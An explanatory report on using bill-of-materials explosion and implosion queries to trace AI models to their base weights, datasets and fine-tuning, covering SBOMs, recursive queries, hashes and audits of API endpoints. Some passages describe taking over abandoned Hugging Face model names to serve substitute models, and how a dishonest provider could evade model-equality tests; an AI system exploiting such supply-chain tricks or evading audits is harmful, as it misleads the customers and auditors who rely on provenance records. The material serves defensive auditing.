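# Bill-of-materials explosion and implosion for tracing AI models to their base weights, datasets and fine-tuning

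## What a bill of materials is and how AI models are built

A bill of materials (BOM) is a structured list of a product's components, with the quantity of each and the assembly it goes into. Manufacturers use it to order parts, work out costs and plan production, and they query it in two directions. An explosion lists everything that went into a finished product, at every level. An implosion, also called a where-used query, lists every product that contains a given component. Software developers later adopted BOMs for programs, and governments and companies are now extending them to artificial intelligence (AI), where the components include trained models and the datasets used to build them.

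BOMs appeal to auditors because they could record provenance, the documented origin and history of an artifact together with the evidence for it. Many organisations that deploy an AI model have adapted one that somebody else trained. IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* points out that they often know little about the data that went into it. If a BOM could hold that history, explosion and implosion queries would recover it. Whether a BOM can hold it depends on how closely a trained model resembles a manufactured product.

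### The factory record

A bill of material (BOM) is a list of all the items, ingredients or materials that one production run of an item requires. This definition comes from Cox and Blackstone and is used by SAS (2018), whose software processes BOMs for manufacturers. Some process industries call the list a formula or a recipe. It is built from two kinds of record. Each part has one part master record, which gives its number, description and unit of measure. Each product structure record links one component to one assembly and gives the quantity. Chaining these links together produces the full bill.

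The SAS manual uses a textbook example, a table lamp from the fictional ABC Lamp Company. Its indented bill, so called because a printed version indents each level further than the last, looks like this:

| Level | Item | Goes into | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lamp | | 1 |
| 1 | Base assembly | Lamp | 1 |
| 2 | Finished shaft | Base assembly | 1 |
| 3 | Steel tubing | Finished shaft | 26 inches |
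| 2 | Steel plate | Base assembly | 1 |
| 2 | Hub | Base assembly | 1 |
| 2 | Screw | Base assembly | 4 |
| 1 | Shade | Lamp | 1 |
| 1 | Socket assembly | Lamp | 1 |
| 2 | Steel holder | Socket assembly | 1 |
| 3 | Screw | Steel holder | 2 |
| 2 | One-way socket | Socket assembly | 1 |
| 2 | Wiring assembly | Socket assembly | 1 |
| 3 | Lamp cord | Wiring assembly | 12 feet |
| 3 | Plug terminal | Wiring assembly | 1 |

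The level number counts the steps down from the finished product. The screw appears twice because it goes into two assemblies. Four screws hold the base together and two sit in the steel holder, so each lamp takes six. A buyer who read only the base assembly's list would order too few. In the where-used list, the screw leads up to the base assembly and the steel holder. The steel holder leads to the socket assembly, and both branches end at the lamp.

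Factories trace a BOM upward when something goes wrong with a part. Oracle's *Understanding Bills of Material*, a guide to the company's manufacturing software, describes using a BOM to find every bill that contains a given part, replace a component wherever it occurs, and work out the effect of a shortage. It also warns that an inaccurate bill can lead to delayed shipments and greater product liability. The software doesn't check the bill against the actual lamp, so its answers are only as accurate as the links people entered.

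### Software and the search for Log4j

A program has components too, mostly libraries of code that its developers import, and those libraries import others. A software bill of materials (SBOM) records them. According to IBM, the first standard format, SPDX, came from the Linux Foundation in 2010 and was used to track open-source licences. OWASP, a software security foundation, followed with CycloneDX in 2017. A US executive order of May 12, 2021 gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM, and the department published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) on July 12.

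The seven data fields in a software bill of materials are the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, the dependency relationship, the author of the record and a timestamp. Quantity is no longer included, because a program that contains a vulnerable library is exposed however many copies it holds. The dependency field records only that software Y includes component X. The Department of Commerce treats derivation, where one component is a modified version of another, as an optional addition. It also asks authors to mark "known unknowns", so that a reader can tell a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies nobody has listed. If the record doesn't say which, the reader should assume that it is incomplete.

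Five months later, a flaw in one small component showed why the upward query matters. Log4j is a free Java tool that logs what a system is doing, and developers had embedded it in thousands of other software packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a contributed feature that turned out to let an attacker take broad control of the machine. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw, now usually called Log4Shell, on November 24, 2021, but another party disclosed it before a fix was generally available. Security staff then had to work out which of their systems contained Log4j, which is an implosion query.

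Hardly anyone could answer quickly. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigates major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that there was no comprehensive list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it. The component was often several levels down in a system, and the people running the system did not know it was there. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. After the emergency had begun, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened a public where-used list of affected products, which was built by hand with help from outside researchers.

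People often cite Log4Shell to argue for SBOMs. The incident clearly showed the need for them, but it is weak evidence that they meet that need. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The board partly blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation on the receiving end. The organisations that coped best already understood where they used Log4j and had mature asset management processes. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with partner agencies in the US and abroad, has since replaced the 2021 baseline and also applies to AI software.

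An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable record of the models, datasets, software and other components of an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which represents the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, calls it an "SBOM for AI" and treats it as an addition to the ordinary SBOM. IBM divides its contents into six areas: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. The lamp's bill has nothing like the last two. Data processing describes work done during manufacture. Datasets are also unusual components, because a model's user normally receives the result of training without the data.

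### From pre-training to a deployed system

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each connection has a strength, called a weight, and that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A finished model is essentially a very large file of these weights, none of which a programmer chose individually.

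The first and usually most expensive stage is pre-training, in which developers expose the model to very large amounts of data so that it learns general patterns. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the result a "base model", and the numbers inside it are the base weights. Developers build later versions from these weights.

Few developers publish the whole sequence. The Allen Institute for AI did so for a family of language models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Next came midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. Each stage had its own dataset. The developers also saved checkpoints, which are copies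 of the weights at a given moment in training. For the larger model, they ran midtraining twice in parallel, merged models from the runs, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. A single base model can therefore combine weights from several training runs.

A base model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training the existing weights on new data, often example requests with good answers. In preference training, they show the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and adjust the weights to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, went through all three in that order. An explosion of it would return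 six datasets, three from the base stages and three from the later ones, plus the checkpoints in between.

Those later stages took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-weight Think model, but time is a poor measure of their influence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the base stage and from extra computation when the model is used. An audit that identified only the base model would miss much of what makes one deployed model differ from another.

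Once weights are public, anyone can go on altering them, and four operations are common:

- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains while leaving the base weights untouched. The two can travel as separate files and come together only when the model runs.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. The result behaves much like the original, but its file is different.
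- A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, for instance by averaging them.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, without copying its weights.

One model can have several of these in its past. For example, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own is a distilled Qwen 32B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by taking weights from Alibaba's Qwen family and training them on text generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. The distilled model therefore has two ancestors, Qwen and R1, but its weights came only from Qwen.

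The product a customer uses is a system built around the weights. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation to instruct the model how to behave. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input. Tools let the model run code, search the web or call other companies' services. The factory analogy fits best here, because an operator can list the documents in a retrieval store and take one out, much as a mechanic removes a screw. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accordingly lists models, databases and other software tools as components of the system.

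### Two meanings of "parent"

Manufacturers and AI developers both use the terms "parent" and "child", but in opposite directions. Oracle's *Parent and Component Relationship* defines the parent as the item that the components go to produce, and *Terminology*, from the manufacturing software maker Infor, calls the component "the child item". The lamp is therefore the parent and the screw is its child. AI developers usually call the base model the parent and a fine-tuned version its child. In their terms, Olmo 3 Base is the parent of Olmo 3 Think, but in manufacturing terms it would be the child.

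This confusion matters when someone asks for "all the children" of a model, because the phrase could mean either explosion or implosion. From here on, this report uses "assembly" and "component" only for manufactured things. An AI model has ancestors, the earlier artifacts used to make it, and descendants, the later models made from it. Explosion finds a model's ancestors, and implosion finds the descendants of a model or dataset.

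### Two audit questions and six premises

An auditor's first question is what went into a model. A hospital about to deploy a medical assistant might ask this to learn which base weights the supplier started from and whether the fine-tuning data included patient records. The second question is which models a given dataset or base model went into. It becomes urgent when someone discovers that an attacker has planted material in a public dataset, or that a widely copied base model has a hidden flaw. IBM expects structured records to help companies isolate compromised datasets and model versions after an attack, which is the same kind of search as the one for Log4j, but with different components. A reliable answer to either question depends on six premises.

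1. Components have stable identities. Part number 1400 is the same screw in every bill at the lamp company. Model names are looser. The Olmo developers extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-weight Think model and released the result as version 3.1, so "Olmo 3 Think" without a version number could mean either set of weights.

2. The edges, as the recorded links are called, have a clear meaning. Every edge in the lamp's bill is an inclusion edge: one thing is physically present in another. AI histories also need derivation edges, which record that one artifact was produced from another that may no longer be present in it. The G7 guidance puts both kinds into one relationship field.

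3. All edges are recorded. A query returns only the links that somebody entered. Alibaba has not released the base model behind Qwen 3 32B, for example, so an outsider's explosion soon runs out of published material. Implosion asks for more, because every maker of a descendant has to have declared where it came from. The Department of Commerce noted in 2021 that proving a component absent takes a complete or nearly complete graph.

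4. Components stay distinct in the product. A mechanic can take the screw out of the lamp and hold it up. Training spreads the influence of a document over weights that millions of other documents have also shaped.

5. The record can be checked by someone other than its author. Anyone can dismantle a lamp, and analysts can often identify libraries inside a finished program. A digital signature on an AI BOM shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, which leaves open whether it was true in the first place.

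6. A fault follows the edges. A recall of cracked screws works because every lamp with a screw from the bad batch has the defect. Software already strains this premise: the Department of Commerce cites vendor data suggesting that only a relatively small percentage of vulnerable components have a security impact where the software actually runs, and one possible reason is that the compiler has removed the affected code. With models the uncertainty is greater, since further training can weaken a flaw in the base, leave it alone, or introduce a new one that no ancestor had.

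## Explosion and implosion as queries on a parts graph

The items in a BOM and the links between them form a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Every item is a node, from the finished product down to the raw materials. An arrow runs from each component to each assembly that uses it directly, and is labeled with the quantity used. Engineers also call this a Gozinto graph, because it shows what goes into what. Explosion follows the arrows backward from a product, and implosion follows them forward from a component.

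Researchers who study AI supply chains draw the same kind of graph. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) treats models and datasets as nodes and defines a node's ancestors as all the nodes that lead to it along a path of arrows. A search procedure that works on a parts list will therefore also work on a model's history, including its derivation edges.

### Total requirements

In a small example, one unit of product P uses two of A and one of B. One A uses three of C, and one B uses one A and four of C. The quantity matrix Q lists these direct quantities in a square table with a row and a column for every item. The entry in row A and column P is the number of A that go directly into one P.

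| Q | P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Each column lists an item's parts, and each row shows where an item is used. Michel Baudin points out in his blog post *The BOM Rap (Part II)* (2020) that the empty rows and columns are also informative. Row P is empty because P goes into nothing else, so P is a finished product. Column C is empty because nothing goes into C, so the factory buys it.

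The zero in row C, column P is correct but no help to a buyer, since every P has C inside its assemblies. To find the total, let d be the list of quantities that customers have ordered and x the list of quantities that the factory must make or buy. The total for each item is whatever customers ordered plus whatever the other items use up:

x = d + Qx

Moving Qx to the left gives (I − Q)x = d, where I is the identity matrix, so x = (I − Q)⁻¹d. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ is the total requirements matrix, T. Each column of T lists everything in one unit of the corresponding item.

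Counting along the arrows leads to the same matrix. Multiplying Q by itself gives Q², which covers items two steps apart. For each two-step path, the multiplication takes the product of the two quantities, and then it adds up the paths. Q³ does the same for three steps. Adding every length of path gives

(I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

This sum stops as long as no item contains itself, either directly or through other items. A path then never revisits an item, so among n items it has at most n − 1 arrows, and Qⁿ and all higher powers are zero. Multiplying the finite sum by (I − Q) cancels every term except I − Qⁿ, which equals I because Qⁿ is zero, so the sum is the inverse of (I − Q).

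For one P, the sum looks like this:

| Steps from P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from Q) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (from Q²) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 (from Q³) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 (from Q⁴) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 13 |

The thirteen C reach P by three routes. Six come inside the two A that go straight into P, four go directly into B, and three come inside the A that B uses. Doing the same for every item gives the whole of T:

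| T | P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 13 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Calculating the parts needed for orders of several products takes one more multiplication. In Baudin's example, customers order 50 of one product, 40 of another and one spare subassembly. The first product contains 38 of a certain screw, the second 15 and the subassembly 10, so the factory needs 2,510 screws.

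The method goes back to *The Use of Mathematics in Production and Inventory Control* (Vazsonyi, 1954). Its sequel (Vazsonyi, 1955) added time, so that the schedule for each assembly can be calculated from the shipping schedule. *A Note on the “Explosion” and “Netting” Problems* (Elmaghraby, 1963) gave a simple algorithm that combines explosion with netting, which means subtracting the stock already on the shelf.

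Computing T was a burden for computers of the time. *The Engineering Change of the Total Requirements Matrix* (1964) says this had kept the method from spreading, and offers a more efficient way to revise T when a design changes. *On the Parts Requirements Problem* (1965) supplies proofs for the inverse formula and for a generalised version of Elmaghraby's algorithm, with tests on small problems. *Mathematical Solution of Parts Requirements Problems* (1965) includes checks on whether a bill is feasible. Size is less of an obstacle now. A plant with 20,000 items has a Q with 400 million entries, but Baudin notes that most are zero and software can store only the nonzero ones.

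### Low-level codes

To find the parts for a single order, a program can skip T and work down from the top. In the example, A makes this difficult because it appears at two levels, directly in P and inside B. If the program processes A when it first reaches it, it counts six C for two A and then finds a third A further down. HCL's *Parts-explosion problem*, a page of database documentation, includes a simple program for listing components but warns that the program does not account for components at more than one level.

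Planning software gets around this with a low-level code, which SAS defines as the lowest level at which an item appears in any bill. The lowest level is the one with the largest number. The program then takes the items in order of their codes:

| Item | Appears at levels | Low-level code | Units needed for one P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3 |
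| C | 2 and 3 | 3 | (3 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 13 |

A component's code is always larger than the code of any assembly that contains it. By the time the program reaches A, it has processed both P and B and computed the full demand for A. It therefore processes each item only once, however many assemblies use it. *Material Requirements Planning*, from advanced-planning.eu, describes a planning run that sorts the items by code and then works through them in sequence.

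The processing order matters even more when some parts are already in stock. Suppose the factory needs three units of A and already has two. It must make one more, which takes three units of C. B needs another four, so the total is seven. A program that processes A twice might subtract the same two units of A each time, calculate that no more are needed, and order only four units of C.

Planning software also needs a rule for where an explosion stops. According to Oracle's *Low-Level Code*, Oracle's system does not explode demand below a purchased item, even if that item has its own BOM. This suits a purchasing department, because the supplier will buy those parts. It is much less suitable for an auditor, because a purchased motor looks the same on the resulting list as a bar of steel with no components.

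People who trace AI models must also decide where to stop. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) charted the ancestry of 15 families of AI models by hand, stopping whenever they reached a website, an online model service or another general-purpose model. They advise anyone drawing such a map to state the stopping rule clearly, which serves the same purpose as marking "known unknowns" in an SBOM.

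### Where-used at one level and at all levels

Imploding C means reading across a row instead of down a column. The single-level answer, row C of Q, is three Cs in each A and four in each B, which leaves out P. The multi-level answer, row C of T, is three in each A, seven in each B and thirteen in each P. The last entry in the row is for C itself, which a where-used list omits.

SAS's *Reporting Macros* can print the multi-level answer in two ways. A summarized where-used list gives each assembly once, with the total quantity. An indented list gives every route to the top, which for C looks like this:

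- C
  - A (3 per A)
    - P (2 A per P)
    - B (1 A per B)
      - P (1 B per P)
  - B (4 per B)
    - P (1 B per P)

P appears three times because three routes lead from C to P. The summary is enough for deciding which products to recall, but a mechanic who has to replace every C needs the indented version, because it shows where to look.

The matrix for implosion is the transpose of the matrix for explosion, so a program can use the same code for both queries if it reverses the arrows for implosion. However, a factory needs only the bills for P, A and B to explode P, while it needs every bill it has to implode C, since any product might use C.

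### Reachability and recursive queries

Many audit questions can be answered without quantities. An auditor can tell whether C is anywhere in P by checking whether a path leads from one to the other, which computer scientists call a reachability problem. Reachability is useful for AI models because we can say that a dataset is somewhere in a model's history even though "four units of this dataset" has no obvious meaning.

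The standard method starts at one node, visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, and keeps a list of visited nodes so that it can skip them if it reaches them again. It processes each node and each arrow at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the total number of nodes and arrows. Hong and colleagues' map of the Olmo 3 models has 681 nodes and 1,357 arrows, which an ordinary laptop can search almost instantly.

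Finding the arrows in the graph takes far longer than following them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, an AI tool that reconstructs a model's ancestry from technical reports, dataset pages and code, then does the same for each ancestor it finds. Users can choose a breadth-first search, which covers one level at a time, or a depth-first search, which follows a single chain as far as it goes. In four well-documented releases, the tool recovered 1,060 source-backed dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. Each step of this search requires reading documents and identifying what they refer to, instead of looking up a row in a table.

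Where the links are already in a database, a recursive query does the work. The one below is in SQL, the usual language for databases. It explodes P from a table called "links", which has one row per arrow:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE needed (item, qty) AS (
    SELECT component, quantity
    FROM links
    WHERE assembly = 'P'
  UNION ALL
    SELECT links.component, needed.qty * links.quantity
    FROM needed
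    JOIN links ON links.assembly = needed.item
)
SELECT item, SUM(qty) FROM needed GROUP BY item;
```

The first part finds the direct components, 2 A and 1 B. The second part looks up the components of whatever the previous round found and multiplies the quantities. Its first round produces 6 C from the two A, and 1 A and 4 C from B. The next produces 3 C from that A, and the one after finds nothing, so the query stops. These rounds match the powers of Q, and the final line adds them up to 3 A, 1 B and 13 C. Swapping "component" and "assembly" and starting from C turns the query into an implosion.

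IBM's *Recursion example* also multiplies quantities along each path and then adds the results. The multiplication is easy to leave out. A parts query in an older edition of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, only adds the quantities and would return 10 C on this data. Crunchy Data's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a copy of a more recent edition, includes the multiplication.

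A query like this follows every path separately, which can be slow. A product with 20 stages, where each stage offers two routes to the next, has only 61 items but more than a million paths from top to bottom. An indented BOM also repeats an item for each path, which is why the lamp's screw is listed twice. If we only need to know what is in a model's history, the query can drop the quantities and use UNION instead of UNION ALL. The database then discards duplicates and looks up each item once.

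### Cycles

All of this assumes that no item contains itself. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records that each C contains one P. One P then needs 13 C, which need 13 more P, which need 169 more C, and the total grows without limit. A program that inverts I − Q directly still returns a total, but it is an impossible −1/12 of a P.

In an assembly plant, a loop is nearly always a mistake in the records, but some loops are legitimate in other uses of the same mathematics. Baudin notes that economists apply it to sales between industries, where the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ is called the Leontief inverse. Steelmakers, for instance, buy machines made of steel. The sum still converges to a sensible total because making a dollar's worth of steel takes much less than a dollar's worth of steel.

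An item that goes into itself shows up as a number on the diagonal of Q, and a simple query finds pairs in which each item goes into the other. Finding longer loops requires a program, such as one that assigns low-level codes. It first gives a code to every item that goes into nothing else, then to items whose assemblies all have codes, and so on. In the example, it codes P, then B, then A, then C. If it runs out of eligible items before everything has a code, the remaining items include a loop. With the clerk's mistake in place, P goes into C, so no item is left at the top and the program can't start. The program processes each link once, so it takes no longer than an ordinary search.

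Databases can also catch loops while a query is running. The PostgreSQL manual recommends keeping a list of the values already visited along each path. Newer versions of SQL have a built-in CYCLE clause, and Modern SQL's *cycle* explains that it stops the query from following a path again once the same values recur. Discarding duplicate rows isn't always enough, because if the rows include quantities, a loop can produce a new number each time round, so no two rows are the same.

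AI records contain loops more often than parts lists do. The framework Hong and colleagues propose allows an arrow from an artifact to itself, and they report models trained on their own outputs. People who upload models also sometimes name a model as its own parent, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) removes these entries before tracing lineages.

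Many of these loops come from using one name for several things. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that an initial version of Claude 4 had accidentally trained on made-up text from Claude 3. This is a loop if the graph has a single "Claude" node, but an ordinary arrow from an earlier model to a later one if each version has its own node. For a similar reason, *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) keeps two graphs of the software packages behind language models, one with a node for every version of a package and one with a single node per package. The second is simpler to read, but merging versions can create false loops.

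If every fixed version has its own node, derivation edges can't form a loop, because nobody can make a model from something that doesn't exist yet. Even a model that learns from its own answers becomes a chain of checkpoints, each of which produced the data for the next. Websites and online model services are harder to handle because they change while keeping the same name. A model may learn from a website that later publishes the model's text, so the graph stays free of loops only if it records which snapshot of the site the developers used.

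### What a design BOM leaves out

The lamp's bill of materials (BOM) describes what every lamp of that type should contain. Factories also keep records of how they make things and what happened to particular units, and people often confuse these records with the BOM. In the table, the lamp examples after the first are hypothetical.

| Record | What it answers | Lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Design BOM | What should each unit contain? | Six screws, part 1400 |
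| Routing | Which operations make it, and in what order? | Cut the tubing, thread it, then fit the hub |
| As-built record | What actually went into this unit? | Lamp 5012 has a substitute screw |
| Lot trace | Which batch did the material come from, and where did the rest go? | Screws from lot 27 went into 800 lamps |

Vazsonyi (1957), in *Scheduling in Job-Shop Type Production*, describes a hypothetical factory in which one lot of an item passes through the first group of machines, then the third, then the second. The parts graph records what the item is made of, but not this order or the schedule. The schedule also changes constantly because lots arrive late or machines break down, so a plan made in the morning may not describe what the factory did by evening.

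An auditor investigating a fault needs the as-built record and the lot trace. Suppose a supplier warns that the screws in lot 27 are cracked. Imploding part 1400 through the design BOM returns every lamp of that type ever made, although only 800 have the bad screws. If the factory ran short one day and used screws from lot 27 in a different product, the query will also miss that product, because its design BOM doesn't list them.

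A good parts list doesn't guarantee that these other records exist. Vazsonyi based his paper on work at Thompson Products, which made fuel pumps among other things. He considered testing his ideas against the history of each lot, but the company didn't have the data, so he had to settle for a simpler hypothesis. He wanted the histories to study timing, but tracing faults would also have depended on lot-level records.

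For an AI model, a published description of the training process is closest to a design BOM combined with a routing. It may differ from what the developers ran. Adhikesaven and colleagues found discrepancies between the artifacts developers released and those they used in training. The as-built record should be easier to keep than in a factory in one respect, because copies of a finished set of weights are identical and a developer has to make the record once per model instead of once per unit. The equivalent of a lot trace would record which snapshot of each dataset the training run used. Without it, an implosion from a poisoned dataset returns every model that lists the dataset by name, including models whose developers downloaded their copy before the attacker changed it.

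## Identifying the component: names, hashes and deployed endpoints

A record of the dataset snapshot or model version used is helpful only if the identifier in it still leads to the same thing years later. AI developers have no exact equivalent of a factory's part numbers, which identify a type of part such as a screw, or its serial numbers, which identify an individual item such as one lamp.

| Identifier | Closest factory equivalent | What it leads to |
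|---|---|---|
| Model name | Part number | Whatever the name's owner currently publishes under it |
| Repository revision | Part number plus the revision of the drawing | One saved state of the model's files |
| File hash | None | Every identical copy of a file, under any name |
| Endpoint address | Serial number on a sealed case | A service whose contents the provider can replace |

### Names that change hands

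Many developers share models through Hugging Face, a website that identifies each model by its publisher's name and its own. This two-part name refers to a repository, a folder of weights, settings and code with a history of changes. Other people's programs often download a model by its name alone.

*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes how strangers can take over these names. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model under it. If a model has been transferred to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from its old name to its new one, so users don't notice the change. But the redirect stops working if somebody registers the old publisher's name and recreates the model there, and users' programs then download that person's files.

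Saraf and Balassiano found names that someone else could register again in the model catalogs of Google and Microsoft and in thousands of open-source projects. They registered an abandoned name from each catalog, uploaded a test model and gained access to the environment that ran it. Google now scans its catalog daily for models whose publishers have disappeared. The tests show that a takeover works, but they don't measure how often attackers have carried one out.

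A bill of materials that lists only names has the same weakness. An explosion could lead an auditor to the newcomer's model, and an implosion would mix the descendants of two unrelated models.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific revision, or keeping a copy in storage that the user controls. Git, the system that manages these repositories, computes each revision's identifier from the files and their history. Somebody who takes over a name can't in practice put different files under an old identifier, so a request for the old revision fails instead of returning the wrong model. If the publisher deletes the repository and nobody has a copy, the record still identifies the exact revision, but the files can't be retrieved.

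### What a hash settles

A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. An auditor who has a supplier's weights can compute their hash and compare it with the one the original developer published. If the two match, the files are identical for all practical purposes, wherever the supplier got them. Hashes also let the graph combine uploads of the same file under different names into one node and separate different models that have used the same name. CISA added the hash and the method of computing it to its minimum elements in 2026.

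A matching hash doesn't show who trained the model, what data they used or whether the model is safe. A digital signature over the hash can show who vouches for the file. The hash covers only the file it was computed from, so a change to the settings or code in the same repository can alter the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the weights.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because retraining a model from scratch changes the hash, but so does quantizing it or saving the same weights in another file format. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how closely quantized copies resemble the originals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy 77.84%. Classifiers trained to tell the originals' text from the copies' text were right about half the time, no better than chance.

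An implosion by hash would treat those two versions of Llama as unrelated. If somebody found a flaw in the original, the query would miss every quantized copy whose creator hadn't recorded a derivation edge. Comparing the weights, unlike comparing the hashes, can sometimes recover a missing edge.

### Datasets that are lists of links

A dataset distributed as files can have a hash too. Some datasets collected from the web are instead lists of links, and each user downloads the pages or images separately. The list can keep the same hash for years while the linked pages change or disappear and expired domains pass to new owners.

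Suppose a list has a million links and 3% of the remaining pages disappear each year. A developer who downloads everything immediately gets a million pages, while one who waits two years gets about 941,000, some of them edited. Both can truthfully record the same dataset name and list hash even though they trained on different data, so that hash can't serve as a lot trace.

The solution is to hash what the developer downloaded, ideally item by item and with the date. An auditor can then check whether a page found today matches the one used in training. A deleted page can't be recovered from its hash, so somebody also has to keep the data. CISA's baseline doesn't require any of this. Its hash field is for executable files, SBOM authors may leave out files that aren't code, and the baseline adds no fields specific to AI.

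### Which model is behind the interface?

Many customers use the deployed model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to an online address, called an endpoint, and gets an answer back. These customers never receive the weights, so they can't hash them. CISA tells authors who don't have the file to mark its hash as unknown, which leaves the top node of the graph with only the name the provider advertises.

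A provider might save money by serving a smaller or quantized model, or switch models when demand is high. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues asked models about technical details such as their size or quantization, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, and a system prompt could often make a model give another model's name. Comparing answers word for word also fails. With random word choice switched off, they sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Auditors therefore can't match a model's outputs exactly, as they would a file's hash, and have to use statistics.

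Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for models with public weights. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy, several times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, agreement is the number of positions where they have the same token. The test then computes a distance:

distance = average agreement within the trusted sample + average agreement within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average agreement between the samples

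If two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint at 14, and one from each at 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 could be chance, the auditor works out how large the distance gets when both samples come from the trusted copy.

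In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, in 77.4% of cases. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights, and some differed by more than a completely different model would have. These results don't prove that the providers swapped models, because the test can't identify the cause of a difference, and an endpoint serving the right weights with a faulty setting could also fail.

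Cai and colleagues examined what happens when the provider tries to avoid detection. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model and the rest from the genuine one, the equality test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized copy, much lower than Gao and colleagues reported. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also spot unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model.

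Honest providers complicate matters too, because they choose different settings and add their own system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these differences from substitution. Their test uses the claimed model's weights to measure how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable token t is under the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the expected value and variance of sₜ under the model's own probabilities. A setting such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, shifts the scores of all the answers together. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. The endpoint fails if there are more of these answers than honest configurations normally produce.

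The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on each of 26 ordinary endpoints that served the claimed model. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Under the same conditions, a version of Gao and colleagues' test detected almost none of the substitutions tried. However, when answers were long, the new test almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release, even when that deployment answered a quarter of 400 requests. This is a serious gap for auditors, because an older release is a likely substitute for a newer one.

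An endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt also usually failed the test. If the weights are exactly as advertised, this is a false alarm for a record meant to identify only the weights, but not for one meant to identify the whole system the customer uses, because the added prompt changes that system.

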